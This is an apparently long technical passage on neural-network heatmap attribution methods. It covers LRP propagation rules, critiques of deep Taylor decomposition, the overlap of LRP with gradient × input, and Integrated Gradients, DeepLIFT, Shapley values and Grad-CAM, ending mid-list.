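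Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy, and they warned that a decomposition that meets the conservation requirement is not unique and may not be meaningful. They suggested a further constraint, that an input with a larger positive contribution to a neuron should receive at least as much of that neuron's relevance as an input with a smaller one. Every rule in the table satisfies this constraint. Samek and colleagues also wrote in 2016 that a good decomposition must meet other criteria too, such as a suitable ratio of positive to negative scores.

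### What the division takes for granted

LRP assumes that the network's layers are a meaningful guide to how it reached its output. The function max(x₁, x₂), whose sensitivity scores jump from one feature to the other, shows what depends on this. Montavon and colleagues build it for non-negative inputs from three hidden neurons:

f = ½ ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ½ ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ½ ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

At (1.01, 1), the positive-only rule gives scores of 0.51 and 0.50, and at (1, 1.01) it gives 0.50 and 0.51. The scores no longer jump, which Montavon and colleagues count in favour of the rule. But x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes the same maximum, and for that network the rule gives 0.01 and 1.00 at (1.01, 1). Nearly all the relevance now goes to x₂, the smaller input, although the two networks agree on every non-negative input. The epsilon rule with ε = 0 gives 1.01 and 0 for both networks, but it brings back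 the jump. In this example, neither rule gives scores that both change smoothly and stay the same across the two networks.

LRP also assumes that features contribute additively to the output. Suppose a model computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where each feature is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 only if both features are present, and 0 otherwise. When both are present, LRP assigns each a score of 0.5 if we ignore the bias. The model 0.5a + 0.5b receives the same scores at that input, although its features act independently. One number per feature cannot show whether features act jointly or independently, so every method that divides the output in this way has the same limitation.

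The bias in that example also keeps the features' relevance from adding up to the output. Under the basic rule, the inputs of neuron j together receive the fraction 1 − (bias / zⱼ) of its relevance. With a bias of −1 and zⱼ = 1, the two features get 1 each, for a total of twice the output. A positive bias absorbs relevance instead. The last section's saturated function, min(1, a + b), can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). At (1, 1) the hidden neuron is inactive and the whole output comes from the bias of 1, so LRP gives both features zero relevance, as sensitivity analysis did.

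Bach and colleagues suggest that the relevance assigned to a bias can be shared among the neuron's inputs if necessary. In a linear model they give every feature an equal share, which conserves the total but credits pixels for a constant that corresponds to no part of the image. Montavon and colleagues leave biases out of the denominators of the alpha-beta rule, so the inputs share the effect of the bias according to their contributions. They also recommend training networks with zero or negative biases, which is of little use to someone who must explain an existing network.

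Finally, dividing up f(x) treats f(x) = 0 as the neutral state, in which there is nothing to explain. Bach and colleagues count it as an advantage that LRP, unlike a Taylor expansion, needs no second point besides the input. But LRP still implicitly compares the input with a zero state, because a neuron with zero activation contributes nothing. Zero suits the yes-or-no classifiers Bach and colleagues had in mind, and if the output is a probability, they subtract 0.5 first.

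Zero works less well as a reference point for the logits of a network with many classes, as Samek and colleagues conceded. Suppose a photograph scores 12 for "rooster" and 11 for "hen", with every other class far behind. The top two scores are close, yet LRP divides up all 12 points, many of which may rest on feathers and a beak that support both classes. Samek and colleagues kept zero because they wanted to test other researchers' classifiers unmodified, and said this put LRP at a slight disadvantage. As with gradients, a user can instead start from the difference between the two logits, which is 1 here and is zero when the classes tie.

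### Different rules at different depths

Practitioners seldom apply one rule throughout a network. A composite assigns different rules to different layers, as in the recommendations of Montavon, Binder and colleagues, in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), which Bermúdez Schettino summarises. For VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, one version runs as follows:

| Part of the network | Rule | Effect |
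|---|---|---|
| Nearest the output | Basic rule, ε = 0 | Follows the signed contributions exactly |
| Upper middle layers | Epsilon rule, ε = 0.25 | Suppresses weak and contradictory relevance |
| Lower layers | Gamma rule, γ = 0.25 | Favours positive contributions and smooths the heatmap |
| Pixels | Box rule | Takes account of the range of pixel values |

The argument for mixing rules is that each has a different weakness. Applying the basic rule to every layer usually gives a noisy heatmap, according to *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023), because contributions that cancel out produce large positive and negative shares in layer after layer. The positive-only rule avoids this, but near the output it ignores neurons that count against the chosen class, even though these neurons help to distinguish, for example, a rooster from a hen.

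Pixels need their own rule because, unlike ReLU activations, they can be negative after their values are centred around zero. The box rule measures each pixel's contribution relative to the permitted value that would contribute least, which is the darkest value if the weight is positive and the brightest if it is negative. A pixel encoded as zero can therefore receive relevance. Both the box rule and the positive-only rule can be derived from Taylor expansions, under conditions described in the next section.

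Several composites are in use. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes one, studied by Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), that uses the basic rule in fully connected layers, where every neuron receives input from the whole layer below, and the alpha-beta rule in convolutional layers, where each neuron receives input from only a small patch. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses a similar composite for tissue images, with ε = 1 in the fully connected layer. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) combines the epsilon rule near the output with the gamma rule in the middle and the box rule at the pixels. For text classifiers, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* reports good results from the epsilon rule alone with a small ε.

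Kohlbrenner and colleagues observed that the best practice of the time, using different rules for different layers, had emerged tacitly from people looking at heatmaps. They set out to measure its effect for the first time, and concluded that it represents the model's reasoning better, locates objects better and separates classes more clearly. Of these findings, better object location is the weakest evidence that the heatmaps are faithful to the model, since a network may rely on the background.

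### What the freedom costs

A user of LRP has to choose a rule and its parameters for every layer, and decide how to treat special layers such as max-pooling. A max-pooling unit passes on only its largest input. Bach and colleagues give all the unit's relevance to that input, while Montavon and colleagues prefer to divide it among the inputs in proportion to their activations, so that the heatmap doesn't change abruptly when another input becomes the largest. Even a published setting such as ε = 0.25 can be ambiguous. Bermúdez Schettino lists one implementation that adds ε unchanged and another that first scales it to the typical size of the layer's denominators.

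The best setting also varies between networks. Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, but that α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. This is likely because the first setting can turn one unit of relevance into 2 positive units and 1 negative unit at each layer. The total stays at 1, but the sum of absolute values triples, and it can triple again at the next layer unless the positive and negative parts cancel.

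Bermúdez Schettino searched for the best parameters using 50 photographs of axolotls and the VGG-16 network, testing 256 combinations of two parameters for each of two composites. Each test replaced image regions in order of relevance and recorded the class score. For the composite in the table above, the best γ was about 0.27 when the most relevant regions were replaced first and about 0.14 when the least relevant were replaced first. The best ε was about 1 in both cases, but this was the largest value tested, so a higher one might have done better. The heatmaps from the best settings looked almost the same. Bermúdez Schettino concluded that no setting is best for every purpose. The search covered only one class and one network, but even there the best setting changed with the criterion.

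If the default heatmaps are unsatisfactory, Montavon and colleagues recommend a similar procedure of trying more rules and keeping the one that does best when the highest-scoring pixels are removed. This is a reasonable way to tune the method, but the same test then can't serve as independent evidence that the chosen heatmap is faithful. Choosing by eye is worse because it favors heatmaps that look plausible, whether or not they are faithful.

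### The case for relevance scores

Proponents argue that these choices offer things that sensitivity analysis cannot, including evidence both for and against a class. In the newsgroup post, some words counted against "medicine", and in the tissue images, red pixels support a class and blue pixels contradict it. However, the positive-only rule, which removed the jump in max(x₁, x₂), also removes the evidence against a class, because it gives no negative scores in the hidden layers when the prediction is positive. Montavon and colleagues advise switching to α = 2, β = 1 when negative relevance is needed.

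Another advantage of relevance scores is that they can be added. A pixel's relevance is the sum over its three colour channels, so there is no need to choose between the largest derivative and the Euclidean norm, and a word's relevance is the sum over the coordinates of its embedding. In 2016, Samek and colleagues summed relevance over whole regions of the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, comparing the totals inside and outside the box around the object for each of the 20 classes. Most of the relevance lay inside the box for aeroplanes and sheep, while the surroundings mattered much more for chairs and sofas. A rule that spreads relevance widely would increase the outside share for every class, so comparing classes under one rule is more informative than looking at the share itself.

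Squared derivatives can also be added together, but they are not shares of the score. LRP also allows a finer analysis, in which a user keeps only the relevance that flows through one neuron or group of neurons and sees which pixels it came from. In Montavon and colleagues' comparison, sensitivity analysis lacks this ability.

Proponents also cite LRP's cleaner heatmaps. In 2015, Samek and colleagues used file size as a measure of noise, because a compressed image is smaller when it has less random detail. On photographs from ImageNet, heatmaps from LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 averaged 13 KB as JPEG files, against 22 KB for sensitivity analysis, and LRP's files were also smaller on two other collections. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference partly to LRP's backward pass, which does not multiply the signal by the on-off slope of each ReLU. The smaller files confirm that LRP's heatmaps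 are simpler, but not that they are more accurate, since a blank heatmap would produce the smallest file.

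## Does deep Taylor decomposition justify the propagation rules?

Conservation alone does not determine which propagation rule to use. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) described the usual choice of rule as mainly heuristic and tried to derive the rules from the Taylor expansion. Other researchers have since cited this derivation as a reason to trust LRP heatmaps. The derivation works well for a single neuron, but extending it to a deep network requires assumptions that often fail.

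### Expanding a function around a root point

Sensitivity analysis expands f around the input itself. Taylor decomposition expands it around a different point x̃, the root point, where f(x̃) = 0:

f(x) = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + higher-order terms

Each term of the sum is one feature's relevance, which is the slope at the root point multiplied by the difference between the feature's actual value and its value at the root point. In Montavon and colleagues' example of a photograph of a building, a good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged, so that only the building's pixels receive relevance.

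The method drops the higher-order terms because they mostly involve several features at once and are hard to divide among them. In a ReLU network, these terms are zero if x and x̃ lie in the same linear region, a connected set of inputs over which the gradient stays the same. If the network has no biases, a root point in the same region as x always exists (Montavon et al., 2017). Shrinking the input towards zero shrinks every neuron's sum by the same factor, so no neuron switches on or off and the output also shrinks towards zero. A root point just short of the origin therefore gives each feature a relevance of (∂f/∂xᵢ) · xᵢ, which is gradient × input. In the last section's example, f = ReLU(a + b) + 2 ReLU(2a − 0.5b) at a = 1, b = 2, the derivatives are 5 and 0. The scores are also 5 and 0, the same as under the epsilon rule with ε = 0.

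If a network has biases, the linear region around an input may contain no root. For example, the saturated function min(1, a + b) equals 1 everywhere in the linear region around (1, 1).

### Why one neuron at a time

Applying the expansion to a whole network requires searching for a root point near the input. Montavon and colleagues note that this search is slow and may fail to find the nearest root, and they consider that it requires too much computation for large image classifiers. A nearby root may also differ from the input by a tiny adversarial change that means nothing to a person, and the gradient there may be as noisy as the shattered gradients described earlier.

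They tried the search on a small network whose input was an image of two handwritten digits side by side. The target output was 100 if one of the digits was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. For each image, they looked for the nearest point where the output fell below a tenth of its original value. The resulting heatmaps left out a large part of the output, because that part was in the terms that the method drops.

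The alternative, deep Taylor decomposition, expands each neuron's relevance as a function of the activations in the layer below. A single neuron is a simple function whose roots are easy to find. On the digits, this version conserved the whole output, but that is weak evidence for the heatmaps because the rules used conserve it by construction.

### How the root point determines the rule

Suppose a neuron has inputs xᵢ, weights wᵢ and a bias b that is zero or negative. The derivation has three steps:

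1. Write the neuron's relevance as R = c · max(0, Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b), where c is a positive constant.
2. Choose a direction v and move the inputs backwards along it until the sum inside the ReLU reaches zero. This is the root point.
3. Multiply each input's distance from the root point by its slope, c · wᵢ. (At the root point itself, the derivation uses the ReLU's slope from the active side.)

The constant cancels, and input i receives

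Rᵢ = (wᵢvᵢ / Σₖ wₖvₖ) · R

Each direction v produces a different rule. Moving only the inputs with positive weights towards zero produces the positive-only rule. The table shows four directions applied to the neuron h₂ = ReLU(2a − 0.5b), whose activation is 1 at a = 1, b = 2.

| Rule | Direction v | Root point (a, b) | Share of a | Share of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |
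| Positive-only rule | (1, 0) | (0.5, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| Squared-weight rule | (2, −0.5) | (0.53, 2.12) | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Box rule, inputs from 0 to 4 | (1, −2) | (0.67, 2.67) | 0.67 | 0.33 |

All four rows are exact expansions of the same neuron, and the shares in each row add up to 1. The rows differ only in the state they compare the input with. For example, the box rule gives b a positive share because b could have been as high as 4, which would have lowered h₂ further.

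Montavon and colleagues chose among the directions mainly by which input values are possible. ReLU activations can't be negative, so they used the positive-only rule in the hidden layers, where its root point is never negative. But the basic rule's root point in the table, (0, 0), isn't negative either. The positive-only rule also doesn't find the nearest root, since the squared-weight root is slightly closer to the input.

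A further requirement, that no score be negative, rules out the basic rule. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that imposing this requirement means assuming the model has no contradictory evidence. They also point out that two useless heatmaps satisfy both this requirement and conservation. One gives every pixel an equal share of the output, and the other gives the whole output to the first pixel.

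### Treating the multiplier as a constant

Step 1 assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant. This is exactly true in the last hidden layer. For example, the relevance of h₂ is 2h₂ because its connection to the output has weight 2.

In lower layers, the derivation is an approximation. If a and b are themselves hidden neurons with more layers beneath them, the positive-only rule gives neuron a relevance of 3 at a = 1, b = 2, so the derivation treats its relevance as the function 3a. But h₁ passes a units of relevance to a, and h₂ passes all of its relevance, 2(2a − 0.5b), so the relevance of a is really 5a − b. Both formulas give 3 at these values, but if b rises to 3, the true relevance falls to 2 while 3a stays at 3.

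In 2017, Montavon and colleagues defended the approximation by arguing that the multiplier depends on the neuron's own activation only very indirectly, through two nested sums. This is plausible for a wide layer if only one activation changes. But moving to a root point changes the inputs to the whole layer, so many activations can change together.

The 2015 paper also tried training a separate model to predict each neuron's relevance from the activations below it. On the digits, this model's heatmaps were similar in quality to those from the constant multiplier. The paper's image classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, departed from the theory in other ways. They had normalisation layers and positive biases, which the derivation excludes. Montavon and colleagues skipped the normalisation layers and treated each positive bias as an extra neuron that could absorb relevance.

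### Root points outside the linear region

The multiplier could be constant if the root point stayed in the input's linear region. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, proved that working layer by layer does not make this easier. A hidden neuron's relevance depends on the layers above it, so the slope of the relevance can change wherever the slope of those layers does. At each layer, a valid root point must lie in the same linear region as the actual activations, for the part of the network from that layer upwards. These regions can be tiny, because in the worst case their number grows exponentially with depth. A valid root point may therefore have to stay too close to the actual activations to represent anything like a photograph with the building blurred out.

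Montavon and colleagues required biases to be zero or negative so that the origin would be a root, but this does not solve the problem. For example, ReLU(a − 1) outputs 2 at a = 3, but its slope at the origin is zero, so an expansion there explains none of that output. For one neuron, we can instead expand at a = 1, where the neuron switches off, and use the slope from the active side, as the derivation above does. In a deep network, other neurons may switch on or off before the path reaches that point, and the propagation rules do not prevent this.

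Sixt and Landgraf checked how often this happens in a network with three ReLU layers, ten inputs and ten neurons per layer. The weights were random and the biases were zero or negative. They drew 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1, computed the root points, and compared the network's gradient at each root point with its gradient at the input. For the gamma rule with γ = 1, only 38.70% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, so at least 61.30% lay outside the valid region. The share outside could be higher, because two separate regions can have the same gradient. The theory requires all gradients to match, and the basic, squared-weight and positive-only rules also failed to meet this requirement.

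For the gamma rule, 13.85% of the root points gave exactly the same network output as the original input, although that output was what they were supposed to explain.

Sixt and Landgraf did not train the network because one counterexample is enough to disprove a general guarantee. Their percentages are weak evidence of how often root points fail in a trained image classifier. They expect more failures in deeper networks because these have more regions, but they did not measure this.

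### Fixed and moving root points

Suppose that every root point does lie in the right region. Sixt and Landgraf then distinguish two cases. If the root points stay fixed when the layer's input changes slightly, the whole layer-by-layer procedure reduces to

Rᵢ(x) = Rᵢ(x̃) + (∂f/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

If the root point is zero and has no relevance, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to gradient × input. Fixed root points are a natural choice because a user would need to find only one for each linear region. But they also bring back the noisy gradient that the method was meant to avoid.

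The other case is a root point that moves with the input, as it does under the positive-only rule. For h₂, that rule's root point is (b/4, b), which moves whenever b changes. The next expansion down differentiates the relevance, so the root point's movement affects that derivative. Take a neuron with activation h, root point h̃ and relevance h − h̃. For every unit increase in h, the relevance rises by 1 if h̃ is fixed, but by 1 − s if h̃ moves by s units, and s can be any number. A user could therefore enlarge, remove or reverse what each neuron passes down by choosing its s.

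Sixt and Landgraf conclude that deep Taylor decomposition can be used to justify virtually any explanation. They prove a formula for how the movement of the root points affects the relevance, then argue informally from it to this broader conclusion. Requiring conservation would narrow the choice but not settle it. The rules used in practice rely on only a few simple directions and treat the multiplier as constant, which leaves out the effect of the moving root points. The result therefore shows that deep Taylor decomposition can't explain why these rules are better than others, but it doesn't show that LRP heatmaps are arbitrary.

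Replacing the ReLU with a smooth activation function would remove the boundaries between regions. But the higher-order terms would no longer vanish, and each layer would add another order of derivative. Sixt and Landgraf think it is unclear how these chains of derivatives would behave.

### Heatmaps that ignore the class

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had already found a practical problem with the rules the theory recommends. They used the box rule at the pixels and the positive-only rule everywhere else to explain the predictions of three ImageNet classifiers. For each image, the heatmaps for the three highest-scoring classes were almost identical, and a heatmap for ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred looked almost the same as those three. In a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the heatmaps for "zebra"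 and "African elephant" each highlighted both animals.

Gu and colleagues proved that dropping the higher-order terms doesn't cause the missing class information, because the same rules follow even if the derivation keeps every term. The theory therefore doesn't explain why the information is missing, and a more precise expansion would not restore it.

Gu and colleagues also reject the theory's assumption about relevance, but they read it too strictly, as saying that a neuron's relevance equals its activation. That is generally false below the last layer. Montavon and colleagues allow relevance to be the activation times a multiplier, so the objection that applies to them is Sixt and Landgraf's, that the multiplier isn't constant.

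Gu and colleagues instead argue that heatmaps hardly change with the class because of the ReLUs and max-pooling units. The same neurons are active whichever class the user asks about, so relevance can reach only the same pixels. But the positive-only rule must also be partly responsible, because according to Sixt and Landgraf, heatmaps do change with the class under the composite that Kohlbrenner and colleagues studied. That composite uses the basic rule instead of the positive-only rule near the output but leaves the active neurons as they were. *When Explanations Lie*, by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, analyses why heatmaps made with the positive-only rule hardly depend on the later layers. The backward pass multiplies matrices without negative entries, and their product quickly approaches a rank-1 matrix, which can produce only one pattern at different strengths.

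### If the theory is only a source of rules

A defender of deep Taylor decomposition can reply that it is a heuristic for designing rules, and that researchers should use tests to judge whether the resulting heatmaps are good. Montavon and colleagues came close to this position in 2017, five years before Sixt and Landgraf's critique, when they advised choosing rules by a pixel-removal test.

The theory has been useful in this role. It produced the box rule, which would be hard to guess, and it turns a vague choice between rules into a choice of what to compare each neuron with, as the table above shows. *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* (2023) still contrasts rules derived from Taylor expansions with LRP rules designed heuristically. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) is more explicit about the freedom involved.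 It describes the root point and the treatment of the bias as the two core design choices. It also notes that earlier work typically set the slope of the activation function to one to enforce conservation, which means that conservation was a reason for choosing the slope rather than a result of the expansion.

The derivation for a single neuron also holds despite the critique, as does conservation, which can be checked by adding up the shares, without Taylor expansions. But a heatmap is not, in general, a valid Taylor decomposition of a deep network, because the root points can lie in the wrong region. The theory also doesn't single out the positive-only rule. Sixt and Landgraf contrast it with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Shapley values are the only division that satisfies a set of four axioms, and deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable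 uniqueness result.

The reply also undermines the argument that the theory makes the heatmaps trustworthy. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview by Holzinger and colleagues that credits LRP with a "theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method". In 2025, the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* still described LRP as "supported by principled theoretical procedures". If the theory is only a heuristic, neither statement is a reason to believe a particular heatmap.

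In 2015, Montavon and colleagues found that the rules they derived from deep Taylor decomposition gave more stable results across networks than LRP with fixed parameters, but that LRP's heatmaps were sharper and tended to assign very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image. They left the reason to future work.

A rule can also pass one test and fail another. Gu and colleagues replaced the 9 × 9 image patch around each heatmap's highest-scoring pixel with average pixel values. With LRP heatmaps, this lowered VGG-16's activation for the correct class by 0.37 on average, compared with 0.08 for a randomly placed patch. Yet the same rules had produced nearly identical heatmaps for different classes.

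## How are the methods grouped, and where do the groups overlap?

Surveys sort the dozens of heatmap methods by the question they are used to answer, the procedure they follow or the choices they leave to the user. Several popular methods belong to different groups depending on the survey. For one common type of network, the distinction between methods that use gradients and methods that propagate relevance disappears, even though it looks like the sharpest one.

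### Sorting by question, procedure or choice

In 2017, Samek and colleagues grouped the methods by the question they answer, into sensitivity analysis and decomposition. Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018), in *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis*, make the same division between saliency maps and relevance methods, but call both "heatmapping". Their overview covers interpretation by people as well as machines, so they assume that an analyst sees only inputs and outputs. To draw a heatmap, the analyst must first train a model to imitate the person or machine being studied. The heatmap then describes that model, which may work differently from the original.

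Methods that remove a feature and measure how the output changes don't clearly fit either group. Blandfort and colleagues classify one such method, prediction difference analysis, as sensitivity analysis, although deleting a feature is a large change and a derivative describes the effect of a tiny one. They list deconvolution and guided backpropagation, which alter the gradient's backward pass, separately from both groups.

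Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*, sort by assumption and implementation. They concentrate on methods that look inside an image classifier, and they form three groups:

- Linearisation methods approximate the network by a linear function and differ in how they find its weights. The group contains the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, deconvolution, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, which stops the gradient at a late layer.
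- Structure-based methods pass the output back through the network by local rules. LRP belongs here, as does DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron with its state under a reference input.
- Adversarial methods use generated images. In one method for medical scans, one generator makes an image that keeps the classifier's decision, another makes an image that reverses it, and the heatmap is the difference between the two.

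This grouping is useful to a programmer, but it says little about what the heatmaps will look like. Ayyar and colleagues compared heatmaps for 284 photographs of Mexican buildings with records of where people looked while judging the architectural style. Among the linearisation methods, the average correlation was 0.40 for Grad-CAM and 0.08 for guided backpropagation. Among the structure-based methods, it was 0.27 for DeepLIFT and 0.08 for LRP. (Agreement with human gaze measures plausibility, so these figures do not rank the methods by faithfulness.)

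Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, classify methods by five choices that someone has to make before computing a score:

| Choice | Question it settles | Method affected |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does the model output when some features are absent? | Shapley values |
| Reference | With which input do we compare this one? | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
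| Path | By which route do we get from the reference to the input? | Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | Occlusion |
| Conservation rule | What total does the network pass back, and how? | LRP, DeepLIFT |

The scheme suits methods whose scores add up to a meaningful total. Sensitivity analysis involves none of the five choices, but it does rest on other assumptions, for example that different features have comparable units.

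Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. This list omits their own fifth choice. In the two-layer example, the epsilon rule and the positive-only rule can share all four and still give b scores of 0 and 2, because the rules themselves differ.

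### When LRP and gradient × input are the same

Ayyar and colleagues write that structure-based methods compute no gradients. This is true of the way LRP is usually described, but LRP with ε = 0 gives exactly the same scores as gradient × input on a ReLU network without biases. To prove it, write xᵢ for the activation of neuron i, or for the value of feature i at the input layer. The claim is that every relevance score satisfies

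Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

At the output neuron, the relevance is f and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1, so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds for every neuron j in some layer. A neuron i in the layer below, connected to j by the weight wᵢⱼ, receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ

An active ReLU outputs its input sum unchanged, so xⱼ = zⱼ and the two cancel. An inactive ReLU has zero relevance, so it contributes nothing to the layer below. This leaves xᵢ multiplied by the sum of wᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ over the active neurons, and by the chain rule that sum is ∂f/∂xᵢ. The claim therefore holds one layer further down, and the same step repeats until the input.

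In the two-layer example, f = ReLU(a + b) + 2 ReLU(2a − 0.5b) at a = 1, b = 2, both hidden neurons are active, so the derivative is 1 + 2 · 2 = 5 for a and 1 − 2 · 0.5 = 0 for b. Multiplying these by the input values 1 and 2 gives 5 and 0, the same scores as LRP.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, credit the ReLU result to earlier work and prove a more general one. For any activation function, the epsilon rule with a negligible ε is the same as gradient × input, except that where backpropagation multiplies by the slope of a neuron's activation function, LRP multiplies by the neuron's output divided by its input sum.

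For an active ReLU, slope and ratio are both 1. For other activation functions they differ, so the equality no longer holds. At an input sum of 2, tanh has a slope of about 0.07 but a ratio of about 0.48, which is its average slope between 0 and 2. The gap can be much larger for a sigmoid, which outputs about 0.5 when its input sum is close to zero. At a sum of 0.01, its slope is 0.25 but its ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule gave no meaningful heatmaps for networks with sigmoid or softplus units (softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU), and they suspect these huge ratios are the reason.

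The equality also fails when ε is larger or when a rule treats positive and negative contributions differently, as some rules in the usual composites do. The proof does not cover units that multiply two signals.

Sarpong and Commey say that the equality fails when a network has biases, but the proof by Ancona and colleagues still works if each bias stays in the denominator, because zⱼ then equals the activation of an active neuron. Conservation does fail in that case, as in the earlier example of ReLU(a + b − 1). Leaving the bias out of the denominator restores conservation, but the scores then no longer match gradient × input.

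On a ReLU network, LRP's basic rule produces scores equal to the gradients multiplied by the pixel values, so the scores fluctuate whenever the gradients do. This undermines the claim by Ayyar and colleagues that LRP avoids the problem of shattered gradients because it computes no gradients. If LRP heatmaps are smoother in practice, the other rules are the reason.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use gradients to divide up a total. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. It averages each partial derivative along the line and multiplies the average by the feature's total change:

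IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The method belongs with decomposition because it explains a difference between two outputs, and also with the gradient methods because it uses gradients to compute the scores.

Integrated Gradients solves the saturation problem in f = min(1, a + b) at a = 1, b = 1, where gradient × input and LRP both gave zero. The straight line from a zero baseline to this input runs through the points (t, t). Both derivatives are 1 until t = 0.5, where the output reaches its cap, and 0 after that. Each derivative therefore averages 0.5 along the line, and since each input changes by 1, each feature receives 0.5. The two scores sum to 1, which equals the rise in the output.

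In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the scores add up to roughly the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline, and to use more points if they don't. A highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000 points. Because the scores have this total, each can be read as a share of the prediction. For example, in a molecule that a network predicted to be active against a biological target, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs contributed −3%.

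In a ReLU network without biases, the derivatives are constant along the line from a zero baseline to the input, so averaging them changes nothing. Integrated Gradients with that baseline therefore equals gradient × input, and so also equals LRP with ε = 0.

Ancona and colleagues propose a division that fits these overlaps better. They call an attribution local if it describes the effect of tiny changes around the input, and global if it describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline. Both kinds explain a single prediction. In the linear model f = 3a + b − 2c, the derivatives are local attributions and the contributions are global. Gradient × input, LRP and Integrated Gradients are all global, while the plain gradient is local.

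### DeepLIFT, occlusion and Shapley values

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on the actual input and a reference input, then passes the difference between the two outputs backwards. Its Rescale rule replaces each neuron's slope with the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its input sum. Suppose a network computes min(1, a + b) as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). When the input changes from the reference (0, 0) to (1, 1), the hidden sum falls from 1 to −1 and the neuron's output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is 0.5, so each feature receives 0.5.

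DeepLIFT approximates the scores from Integrated Gradients in a single backward pass. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods' scores usually correlated very highly. The exception was a recurrent network whose gates multiply signals, where DeepLIFT's scores need not add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Like LRP, DeepLIFT also assumes that the network's division into neurons is meaningful.

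Occlusion needs no backward pass. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey patch across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Replacing one feature at a time gives the leave-one-out score. The method assumes that the network responds to the replacement as it would to a missing feature. The heatmap also depends on the size of the patch. In one photograph tested by Ancona and colleagues, it focused on the main subject only with larger patches.

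Leave-one-out scores generally don't add up to the output. In min(1, a + b) at (1, 1), removing either feature alone changes nothing, so both scores are zero, but removing both lowers the output by 1, so the scores would have to sum to 1. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they compared predict the effect of removing every set of features only if the model behaves linearly.

Shapley values handle such cases by adding the features one at a time, recording how much each changes the output, and averaging over all possible orders. In min(1, a + b), the first feature added contributes 1 and the second contributes nothing, so each receives 0.5. In the two-layer example, a contributes 5 if added first and 3 if added second, while b contributes 2 if added first and 0 if added second. The Shapley values are therefore 4 for a and 1 for b. Gradient × input, LRP with ε = 0, and both DeepLIFT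 and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline give 5 and 0 for the same example.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every combination of present and absent features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond 20 features. It also requires a value function, which defines the output when some features are absent. One option replaces absent features with fixed or randomly drawn values, which can create unrealistic (off-manifold) inputs. Another averages the model's output over the values that usually accompany the features still present, so the scores reflect correlations in the data as well as the model. The two options agree only if the features are independent.

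### Deconvolution, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Deconvolution, also by Zeiler and Fergus, and guided backpropagation, by Springenberg and colleagues, differ from the gradient only in how they pass the signal back through a ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at neurons that were inactive. Deconvolution blocks negative signals, regardless of whether the neuron was active. Guided backpropagation blocks the signal if the neuron was inactive or the signal is negative.

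Both methods assume that negative signals can be discarded, which can erase a feature that raised the output. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) outputs 0.8 at a = b = 0.4, and both derivatives are 1. The hidden neuron is active but receives a backward signal of −1, which both methods block, so both features get a score of zero. The scores also have no fixed total, so neither method is a decomposition. Guided backpropagation is popular because its heatmaps are sharp, but they change little when random weights replace the learned ones.

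Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju and colleagues, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. This layer consists of feature maps, small grids that each record where one learned pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM works in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradient over each map to get one weight per map.
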